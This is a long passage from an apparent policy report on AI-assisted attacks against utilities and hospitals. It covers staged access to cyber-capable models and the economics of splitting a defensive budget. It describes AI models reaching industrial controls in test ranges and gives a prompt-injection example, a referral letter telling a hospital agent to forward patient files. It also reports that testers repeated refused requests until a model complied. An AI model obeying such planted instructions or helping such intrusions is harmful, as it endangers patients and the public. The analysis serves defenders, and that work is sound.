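On the same day, the attackers stopped a steam turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the attack in eleven steps. The table groups these steps into five stages and adds the recovery. The analysis doesn't attribute any step to AI, so the last two columns are judgments about where AI could have helped.

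| Stage | What happened | AI's help to the attacker | AI's help to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker took over a wind farm's firewall. Its login page faced the internet and asked for no second login step. | Some: trying known flaws and reused passwords at many sites | Little: an ordinary check finds the missing step |
| Crossing over | Through the farm's cellular router, the attacker entered a private mobile network that the local grid operator managed, and scanned it from 18 December. | Some: sorting the results | Some: noticing that one site's router was scanning the others |
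| Reaching the plant | A controller at the heat plant accepted the default administrator password. The attacker tunneled through it into the plant's own network. | Little: default passwords are easy to look up | Little: somebody has to change the password |
| Reconnaissance | Over a week, the attacker scanned the plant's network, failed to get into its firewall and connected to three Siemens PLCs. | Much: working out what each device does | Much: flagging unusual traffic over several days |
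| Disruption | The attacker stopped PLCs, locked them with a password and made ten network devices unreachable. | Little: scripts probably did much of this already | Little: automatic responses are risky in a running plant |
| Recovery | Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded saved copies of their programs. | Little | Some: telling an attack from a fault, but not doing the repairs |

The turbine stopped at about 7:00 a.m., and staff began repairs about half an hour later, while the attacker was still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. Staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day. The attacker had wrecked the controller used to get in, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

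AI would probably have made the most difference to reconnaissance. The attacker began scanning the mobile network 11 days before the turbine stopped, which was long enough for a person or an automated system to notice. An attacker who could do the same work in an hour would leave a human team almost no time. But the attack also depended on a setting that let any device on the mobile network contact any other. Turning that setting off would have blocked this route however fast the attacker worked. CERT Polska found the same setting at many other Polish organizations and believes it is widespread abroad.

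A much larger heat plant, with nearly half a million customers, did better against the same campaign. Intruders took control of its privileged accounts and tried to spread a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software detected and blocked it. Signs of an intruder had been present for months, so although the plant's automatic protection was good, its monitoring was weak.

### AI on industrial test ranges

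Cooling Tower, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) practice network for industrial attacks, is a seven-step scenario, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 failed soon afterwards. Both got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so neither failure necessarily means that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, as AISI cautioned about Mythos Preview.

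In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. The result shows that a model can get from an office network to industrial controls when nobody interferes, as is roughly the case at a small water utility at night.

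Help Net Security describes a laboratory test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran on real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged like a factory. AI models met all eight goals, and in one run a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own command languages. Firewalls and other defenses slowed the models but did not stop them. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote motor start. The rules required human approval before any equipment moved. Booz Allen sells security services, so the test would be worth repeating independently, ideally with a defending team.

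A third test measured only how well models plan attacks. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, and the best open-weight model did so 36% of the time. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, so "workable" is a weaker standard than Booz Allen's.

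### Is physical harm imminent?

Because of these results, some people expect that AI-assisted attacks will soon destroy equipment or poison water. Others usually reply that an attacker needs to understand the physical process, and that operators can run the plant by hand if the computers fail.

An attack on an Israeli food producer illustrates the importance of process knowledge. The intruder locked certain refrigeration valves open, liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but knowing which valves would ruin the compressors takes refrigeration engineering. Help Net Security contrasts this attack with ZionSiphon, malware that targeted Israeli water plants but never did anything, and attributes the difference to knowledge of the process.

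ZionSiphon is a weaker example than it seems, though. Its makers knew they wanted to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but a logic error made the malware delete itself, and several of its functions were unfinished. AI is especially good at fixing code, so better tools might have brought ZionSiphon much closer to working, even if its makers learned nothing about water treatment.

AI has also begun to make up for attackers' lack of industrial knowledge. In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, with no apparent interest in its industrial equipment. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified a server as a gateway to that equipment, rated it a valuable target and tried lists of likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos, which sells industrial security, found no new industrial capability in the attack but thinks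 AI makes such equipment easier for intruders to notice.

An attacker who recognizes the gateway still has much to learn about the plant before knowing which valve to open. A model can supply general engineering knowledge from textbooks and manuals, but each plant has its own pipes, limits and alarms. Some of that information is in the programs stored on the plant's programmable logic controllers, and the FBI has found that attackers copied such files from American controllers. A model that reads these files well could supply much of the missing detail, though nobody has shown this in a real attack.

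How much process knowledge an attacker needs depends on the harm they want to do. The July attackers needed almost none to cause pressure loss and flooding, because they did it by locking operators out. Destroying a chosen machine requires much more, and injuring many people usually also requires defeating several independent safeguards, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of the computer's commands.

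Manual operation has proved useful. Gus Serino, a specialist in water security, told Lyngaas that the sector's inherent resilience had helped limit the effects in Minnesota. But manual operation works only if operators know that something is wrong. Mondaq describes related attacks in which intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. In the Booz Allen test, a model identified a similar attack as possible.

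Manual operation also takes people. Suppose a contractor has three technicians, each of whom can restore one water system a day. A single town that is attacked would have its controls back in a day, but if attackers hit 30 towns at once, staff in the last town would have to run the pumps by hand for ten days. AI that lets a small group attack more places at once would therefore strain manual fallbacks even if each attack stayed as crude as before.

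AI therefore makes it easier to find industrial equipment, write working tools and, to some extent, understand the process. It does not remove mechanical safeguards or make governments less likely to retaliate. Short interruptions already happen without AI. More interruptions and the occasional destroyed machine seem likely over the next few years, but the evidence so far doesn't support a forecast of imminent mass casualties.

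### AI agents as a new way in

Hospitals and utilities can also create new weak points by giving AI agents their own accounts. An agent that books appointments, orders supplies and answers staff questions needs access to the systems for all three tasks, so it becomes a component that those systems share within the organization.

Attackers can misuse an agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, a referral letter to a hospital might contain an instruction to forward patient files to an outside address. If the agent can open those files and send email, it may forward them without the attacker needing a password.

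Stealing an AI agent's credentials is even simpler than deceiving the agent. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens (digital keys that replace a password) from Drift, an AI chat service that companies connect to their customer databases. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of organizations.

The danger is greater if the agent can control machinery. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a single gateway had open, logged-in connections to fourteen industrial devices, so an attacker with access to the gateway could reach all of them. An agent that supervised a water plant would need similar connections.

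The safest arrangement is to let an agent read plant data but not send commands. A *data diode*, which passes information in only one direction, can enforce this no matter what the agent reads. The agent can then warn staff about unusual pump behavior, but it can't disconnect an intruder. If operators want it to act, they can limit each action in the controller itself, for example by setting a maximum chlorine dose that no remote command can change.

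### Exposure by sector

The ratings below are rough judgments. The repair times are based on a few publicly known incidents, and hospitals and utilities probably resolve many smaller ones without telling anybody. Help Net Security also reports a 2026 attack, relevant to the electricity row, that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days.

| Sector | Exposure | Repair time | Consequence | Dependence |
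|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | High: many small utilities, some with PLCs on the open internet | Hours or days to regain control, years to replace old equipment | Lost pressure, flooding, possible contamination | Needs electricity and outside contractors; hospitals and homes need it |
| Electricity and heat | Mixed: weak passwords at small sites, stronger protection at some large plants | Hours to days to restart; patches can wait months for a shutdown | Loss of heat or power, though the grid can absorb the loss of some small sites | Needs equipment makers and communication networks; almost every service needs it |
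| Hospitals | High: many suppliers, and systems that can't stop | Days to months after ransomware | Delayed treatment and sometimes deaths | Need laboratories, software companies, water and power |
| Local government | High: small technical teams running many services | Days to weeks | Interrupted public services and payments | Needs shared contractors and login services; residents need it in emergencies |
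| Software, cloud and identity suppliers | Lower for each company, but one breach is worth more to an attacker | Minutes or hours to withdraw a fault, days or weeks for customers to recover | Many services stop together | Every other sector in the table needs them |

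## How much time does restricted access give defenders?

Many hospitals and utilities would need months to close the gaps that a better bug-finding model could expose. Under *staged access*, an AI developer tries to give them that time by releasing a new model, or its most dangerous abilities, to selected defenders first, so they can fix flaws before attackers can search for them with a comparable model.

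### Why a lead could help defenders

The argument for staged access depends on how AI capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write a model's performance p as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

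Here i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As these improve over time, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the *performance effect*).

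Suppose finding flaws in a web browser requires an AI model with a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the leading developer has a better model, which could already have found the flaws the individual's model can exploit. Pilz and colleagues add that if performance stops rising and others catch up, the leading developer can still run many more copies of its model for defense.

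They make an exception for fields that inherently favor attack. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. In such fields a head start may never produce a defense, so governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself.

Their model also allows a rough estimate of the lead, though they don't make one. If the effective computing that a dollar buys doubles every d months, and the leader spends k times as much as a follower, then:

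follower's delay = d × log₂(k)

One estimate of the delay combines two trends. Image-recognition algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every nine months, and chips doubled in value for money about every two years. Together these imply that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 6.5 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be almost 22 months behind.

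### Who received access

Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the launch, it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

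OpenAI has relied more on checking who its users are. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided its Daybreak program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for tasks such as writing exploits to test a system.

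The tiers differ greatly on the most sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in a company test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%.

GPT-6 Astra went to Daybreak customers on 3 September, ahead of a broader release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By the end of November, the tiers no longer determined who could use Astra, only how readily it answered cyber requests. OpenAI listed these rules on its help pages:

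| Access | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Only with separate approval |

Two of these rules were new in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers on 5 November, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports. Later that month, OpenAI relaxed Astra's safeguards for Blue users in organizations that also have Red. A hospital with only Blue still gets the same version of Astra as any other paying customer.

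### Who was left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 do, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be 0.1% of them. Membership understates the program's reach, because Microsoft's customers also benefit when Microsoft fixes flaws, but they still have to search their own settings for them.

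*Open-source maintainers* often work alone, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI says they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to get Blue. Separately, more than 30 projects, including cURL and Python, joined an OpenAI initiative that helps maintainers turn findings into fixes. By comparison, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

*Small operators* may have nobody who could run the model. A contractor with Daybreak access can test a town's pumping station if the town explicitly authorizes it, but cannot build Daybreak into a service for its customers. To do that, it has to join a separate program in which approved partners put OpenAI's models into security products and managed services. Going through one of these partners is probably the most realistic option for a small water utility.

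Other countries' access depends on decisions made in the United States. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan warns that prices, company policies or export controls could interrupt Britain's access. The US government has already used an export control to order the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

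### How long is the lead?

Defenders' head start ends roughly when open-weight models match the restricted ones, because anyone can run open-weight models without supervision. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

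The lag varies with the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a closed model seven months older that was not a leader when it was released, so its lag was longer than seven months.

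These lags are much shorter than the 22 months calculated above. With a doubling time of 6.5 months, a lag of four to seven months would mean the leaders spend only 1.5 to 2.1 times as much as the followers. The leaders probably spend far more than that, in which case the followers must be catching up in other ways, such as finding better methods or learning from the leaders' models.

Cost also matters to attackers. A long run on a practice network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, at its developer's prices. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

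It is less clear how long the lead of Mythos Preview, announced in April, will last. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. If the usual lag held, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

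In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind leading American models in cyberattack ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests by AISI and its American counterpart, including one of exploit writing. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. But this gap can't be converted into months without knowing when American models passed 32%. Kimi K3 also came out too early to show whether the usual lag would hold for Mythos Preview.

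### Is four months enough?

Take a lead of 120 days, and suppose for illustration that defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and 90 to disclose and fix it:

120 − 30 − 90 = 0 days left to install the patch

A hospital that takes 30 days to install the patch would be exposed for 30 days if attackers could use the flaw as soon as they had a comparable model. In practice they would have to find it too. Let L be the lead, A the time attackers need to find the flaw, and F, D and I the times defenders need to find it, disclose and fix it, and install the patch. Then:

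days to spare = L + A − F − D − I

If attackers also need 30 days to find the flaw, the hospital finishes with zero days to spare. The table changes one number at a time. The figures are invented except for the 56-day delay, which is how long Glasswing's second group waited.

| Change | Days to spare |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The lead is 210 days | 90 |
| Defenders fix flaws in 30 days instead of 90 | 60 |
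| Attackers find the flaw in 5 days instead of 30 | −25 |
| Defenders get access 56 days late | −56 |
| The hospital takes 90 days to install the patch | −60 |
| Another developer releases a comparable model without safeguards on day 60 | −60 |
| A thief copies the model on day 30 | −90 |

The 56-day delay matters because water and healthcare, which patch slowly, were poorly represented in Glasswing's first group. Giving the slowest sectors access first would make better use of defenders' head start, at least where those sectors have staff or contractors who can act on the findings.

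*Faster patching* is the change that defenders control most directly. The Vanguard USA relays reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue, using GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepare patches for 948 potential issues. Including a patch with a bug report saves the maintainer work, but someone still has to check the patch, and open-source maintainers have already fallen behind on Anthropic's bug reports.

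*Independent discovery* can end the lead much sooner. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates GPT-5.5's release to about two weeks before 7 May, roughly 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers couldn't freely use its full ability. But if OpenAI had released it without them, restricting access to Mythos Preview would have given defenders little more than two weeks.

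Theft shortens defenders' lead only against whoever has the stolen model. An intelligence agency that copied a model's parameters could use the model immediately without safeguards, but would probably keep it secret. Hospitals would then still have a head start against criminal gangs.

Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling Claude on a large scale. A White House official made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, to which Moonshot had not responded. If distillation speeds up followers, staged access may lengthen the lead, because fewer accounts can collect the new model's outputs.

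*Misuse of permitted access* becomes more likely as a program grows. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one case in a year is 18% with 200 members and over 99% with 5,000. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry extra risk, and uses identity checks, monitoring and hardware keys to limit it. An abused account is less dangerous than a stolen model because the developer can close the account.

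### Restriction or openness?

Restricting a model keeps more options open than publishing it, because a developer can relax restrictions later but can't take back published parameters. Safeguards inside an open-weight model are also weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times until it complied. But delay also causes permanent harm, such as a break-in that a hospital could have prevented with access to the restricted model.

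Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending its network plans to another company, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it not to change or disappear. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

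That complaint is stronger when attackers have more capable models. If an open-weight model can already find a flaw, stopping a defender from looking for it with a closed model protects nobody. If only the closed model can find it, restriction may prevent attacks, but it also delays the repair. It therefore makes sense to relax restrictions on an ability as open-weight models acquire it. OpenAI's rules partly follow this pattern, since Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

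Dependence on a few companies is harder to solve. In a RUSI commentary, Tuncdogan recommends that Britain use the best commercial models for ordinary work and open-source or domestic ones for sensitive code, through a British platform that can switch between them. This would protect Britain from losing all its tools at once, but it requires good open-weight models, so a ban on releasing them would make the dependence worse. Tuncdogan also expects AI bug-finders to become standard tools for both attackers and defenders, as earlier hacking tools did, and thinks the danger will be greatest before defenders adapt. If he is right, restricting access even temporarily could be worthwhile.

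Moonshot has tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company said it had reduced the model's hacking ability but still planned to publish the parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Users would still have a private model they could adapt, but defenders, like attackers, would probably lose some ability to find bugs. The protection also depends on how hard it is to restore the model's hacking ability. Independent testers could measure this by retraining the model on hacking exercises and recording the time and money required.

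## How should a limited defensive budget be divided?

Early access to an AI model helps only the defenders who can pay somebody to act on its findings, and no government can pay for everything that hospitals, utilities and banks need to fix. Putting each additional dollar where it prevents the most harm is a better rule than giving the most money to whatever faces the biggest threat.

Suppose attacks cost a hospital $50 million a year on average and a water utility $10 million (invented figures). Another $1 million spent on defense would save the hospital only $500,000, because its old machines can't run patched software. The same $1 million would save the utility $5 million, because nobody there has changed the default passwords. The money should go to the utility, even though attacks cost the hospital five times as much.

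### How much is protection worth?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, apply this reasoning to a single company. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If the company spends z on security, the chance of success falls to S(z, v). Then:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

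The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. One formula Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. With v = 50%, L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, the company starts with an expected loss of $200,000. It should spend about $41,000, which lowers the expected loss to about $141,000. Reducing the loss further would cost more than it saves.

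Their best-known result is that for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss, vL. The number is easiest to derive from a simpler formula, S = v × e^(−kz), in which every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The company stops when kvL × e^(−kz) = 1, so z = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by vL gives:

best spending / expected loss = ln(kvL) / (kvL)

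The function ln(x)/x is never larger than 1/e, which it reaches when x = e.

The 37% bound is a maximum, and the best amount is often far lower. For example, if a hospital has an expected loss of $50 million and each million it spends halves the remaining loss, the fifth million prevents about $1.6 million of harm and the sixth only $0.8 million. The hospital should therefore spend $5 million, or 10% of its expected loss, although the bound would allow $18 million. If AI doubled the expected loss to $100 million, the hospital should spend only one million more.

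The bound also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it minds a sure loss of $1 million as much as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. The company is assumed to face one threat and to be able to buy security in small amounts, with no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, so their result fits a bank's customer records better than a city's drinking water.

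*Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the bound to many more formulas. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the bound holds whenever S is log-convex in spending. Roughly, this means that no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

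Some real purchases break this condition. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, and nearly 100% if one technical requirement is dropped. These cases start from threats that a fixed sum can eliminate completely. A utility might similarly face an expected loss of $100,000 from an old controller that it can replace for $90,000. Spending less would not replace the controller, so the utility should spend 90% of the expected loss.

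Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable system isn't always the best place to spend. In one of their two families of formulas, the most vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to secure. With the same L and α as above, the company should spend nothing on systems whose vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. In the other family, it should spend the most on the most vulnerable systems. A vulnerability score alone is therefore not enough to decide where to spend, because it doesn't include the cost of a fix. For example, a pump controller that anyone can reach over the internet is extremely vulnerable, but unplugging its modem may cost almost nothing.

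### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

The value of the next dollar also depends on how the efforts of different organizations combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, which it illustrates with city walls. The table gives a cyber example of each.

| Case | Security depends on | Cyber example | Where the next dollar should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weakest link* | The smallest effort | Twenty clinics share a private network on which any device can contact any other, so an intruder needs to enter only one clinic | The worst-protected clinic, until it matches the next-worst |
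| *Best shot* | The largest effort | Several teams try to write a patch for a flaw in a shared library such as Log4j, and users need only the best patch | The team that can do the work most cheaply |
| *Total effort* | The sum of all efforts | Hospitals report scam websites to a shared blocklist, and every report makes the list more complete | Whoever can add reports most cheaply |

Left to themselves, organizations rarely divide the work this way. In Varian's total-effort and best-shot cases, the organization with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others benefit without contributing (*free riding*). That organization still does too little because it ignores what the others gain, and another might be able to do the work at lower cost. In the weakest-link case, every organization matches the effort of the one with the least to gain relative to its costs, because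 any extra effort achieves nothing.

Adding members with different costs therefore helps the blocklist, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can contribute cheaply. But it hurts the shared network, because the group is also more likely to include somebody for whom security is very expensive.

Many cyber problems combine these cases. Writing a patch for the hospital portal is a best-shot task, but if the 500 hospitals that use it are connected to each other, installing the patch is a weakest-link task. Once a good patch exists, the next dollar should therefore go to installing it.

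### When attackers choose their targets

Attackers, unlike storms, can respond to how a defender spends its budget. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyzes how to divide resources against an adversary who picks targets strategically. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) solves a version in which the defender allocates first and the attacker then chooses where to strike. The defender's best plan is to make the attacker's most attractive option as unattractive as possible. If attackers gain in proportion to the harm they do, this means minimizing the worst expected loss.

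For example, suppose the government has $3 million to divide among the hospital, the water utility and the bank. The expected loss from an attack is $50 million at the hospital, $48 million at the water utility and $20 million at the bank, and each $1 million spent defending a target halves the expected loss there. These figures are invented.

| Spending on hospital, water, bank ($ million) | Hospital loss | Water loss | Bank loss | Worst loss |
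|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 6.3 | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 25 | 24 | 10 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 25 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 12.5 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

Giving everything to the most threatened target barely helps, because attackers switch to the water utility. The best split is $2 million for the hospital and $1 million for the water utility, which leaves a largest loss of $24 million. The planner can find this split by assigning $1 million at a time to whichever target has the largest remaining loss.

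Now suppose AI makes industrial equipment easier to attack and banks easier to defend, so the starting losses become $50 million for the hospital, $72 million for water and $10 million for the bank. The best split is then $1 million for the hospital and $2 million for water, which cuts their losses to $25 million and $18 million. If the government keeps the old split, their losses are $12.5 million and $36 million. The worst loss is then $11 million higher with the same budget.

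In both versions, the best split also minimizes the total of the three losses. This stops being true if money works better in some places than others. Suppose the original losses are the same, but each million cuts the hospital's loss by only 10%. To minimize the total, the government should give two million to water and one to the bank. The total falls to $72 million, but the hospital's loss stays at $50 million. To minimize the worst loss, the government should give two million to the hospital and one to water. This lowers the worst loss to $40.5 million, but the total is $84.5 million.

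The right goal for dividing the budget depends on how many attacks to expect. A gang with time for only one attack will choose a single target, so the defender should minimize the largest loss that an attack on any one target could cause. If attackers will hit every target anyway, the defender should minimize the total loss. AI that saves attackers labor lets them attack more targets, which makes the total loss more important.

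*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) shows that protecting a target can be harmful if it diverts attackers to another target where they do more damage. In the paper's model, an attacker sees the defenses and can strike only one target, so a target can be "too secure". For example, if new defenses at a bank lead a gang to attack an unprotected hospital instead, the harm might rise from $20 million to $50 million. Defenses can also divert attackers to less valuable targets, so a few minor attacks on those targets may be a sign that the defense is working.

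How readily attackers switch targets depends on who they are. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign left well-protected networks for easier ones. A spy who wants one patient's file can't get it from another hospital, so protecting the hospital that holds it doesn't endanger its neighbor.

### What if the estimates are wrong?

Small errors near a tipping point change the best split but do little harm. Larger errors do a lot of harm, and an error about how effective the spending is can do as much harm as an error about the threat. The table shows what happens if the government trusts the original estimates and chooses the 2, 1, 0 split.

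| What is actually true | Best split | Worst loss with the best split | Worst loss with 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are correct | 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 24 |
| The water loss is 52, not 48 | 1, 2, 0 | 25 | 26 |
| The bank loss is 30, not 20 | 1, 1, 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Each million cuts the water loss by a quarter, not half | 1, 2, 0 | 27 | 36 |
| The losses are 50, 72 and 10 | 1, 2, 0 | 25 | 36 |

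A planner who can't tell whether AI has already changed the losses to $50 million, $72 million and $10 million should choose the division 1, 2, 0. The worst loss is then $25 million either way. Compared with the best division under the old estimates, that is $1 million more if those estimates still hold and $11 million less if they don't. If both possibilities are equally likely, perfect information would lower the average worst loss by $0.5 million, so a study that costs more than that wouldn't be worthwhile.

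The government could do slightly better by spending one million on the hospital and one million on water now, and holding the third until it knows more. It could then reach the best split whichever estimates prove right, but one of the two targets would stay more exposed in the meantime.

The government may also be wrong about what attackers want. A ransomware gang wants payments, and cares about harm to patients only if it makes a hospital pay. Suppose the gang expects $6 million from the bank, $4 million from the hospital and $1 million from the water utility, and each million of protection halves these sums too. By Powell's rule, the government should spend about $1.8 million on the bank, $1.2 million on the hospital and nothing on water. The gang then expects about $1.7 million from either the bank or the hospital. If the government protects the bank slightly less, the gang will choose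 the bank, where an attack does about $6 million of harm, compared with about $22 million at the hospital.

This plan works well against the gang but very badly against a hostile state that wants to cause disruption, because the water utility still has an expected loss of $48 million. Bier argues that uncertainty about attackers' aims is the main reason to spread protection over several targets. Learning more about those aims can therefore be more useful than adding another layer of protection.

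### When to buy shared fixes or resilience

Some spending protects every target at once. Powell's 2007 article gives border defense, intelligence and operations against terrorists as examples. In cyberspace, the equivalent might be repairing a program that everyone uses or shutting down a gang's servers.

Suppose the hospital, water utility and bank all use the same remote-access software, and a fix for it costs $1 million and cuts each of the original losses by 30%. If the government buys the fix and spends $1 million each on the hospital and the water utility, the losses are $17.5 million, $16.8 million and $14 million. The largest is well below $24 million, the lowest worst loss possible when the whole budget is split among individual targets. Buying the fix would lower the worst loss more than target-by-target spending if it cut each loss by just over 4%, but it would have to cut them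 by more than 18% to do the same for the total loss.

Shared fixes become much more attractive as the number of targets grows. Bier finds that a central planner facing a great many similar targets should protect none of them individually, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. For example, attackers might strike one of 500 hospitals each year and cause a $50 million loss. Halving that loss by spending $1 million on every hospital would cost $500 million and save $25 million a year. A $1 million repair to software the hospitals share would save $5 million a year even if it cut the loss by only 10%.

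This calculation changes if AI lets attackers strike more often. With 20 attacks a year, protecting all 500 hospitals individually would save $500 million, just enough to cover its cost. Bier's advice also assumes the targets are similar. If attackers strongly prefer a few, protecting those few can still be worthwhile.

The budget for a shared fix should also cover its installation and, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, a gradual release.

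Resilience is most useful when nobody knows how the attack will come. RAND's *Consequence Prevention* points out that spending on stopping terrorist attacks may produce no benefit if the threats differ from those that planners expected. The same is true of computer systems. Let r be the share of a hospital's expected harm that comes through one route, a the proportion of that harm that a barrier would stop, and c the proportion of all harm that resilience would remove. For the same money, resilience is better if:

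c > r × a

If 40% of the harm comes through the portal and a new barrier would stop 80% of that share, the barrier removes 32% of all harm. If backups and practiced paper procedures would remove 35%, they are the better purchase. If AI helps attackers find other ways in and the portal's share falls to 20%, the barrier removes only 16%, while the backups work as well as before.

Resilience also helps when there is no attacker. Powell analyzes threats that are only partly strategic, such as disease, which can come from terrorists or a natural outbreak. Similarly, a hospital that can work on paper for a week is ready for ransomware, a faulty update or a power failure. But it still needs prevention, because backups can't make stolen records private again or undo harm to a patient in the first hour.

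### Why operators underinvest, and who should pay

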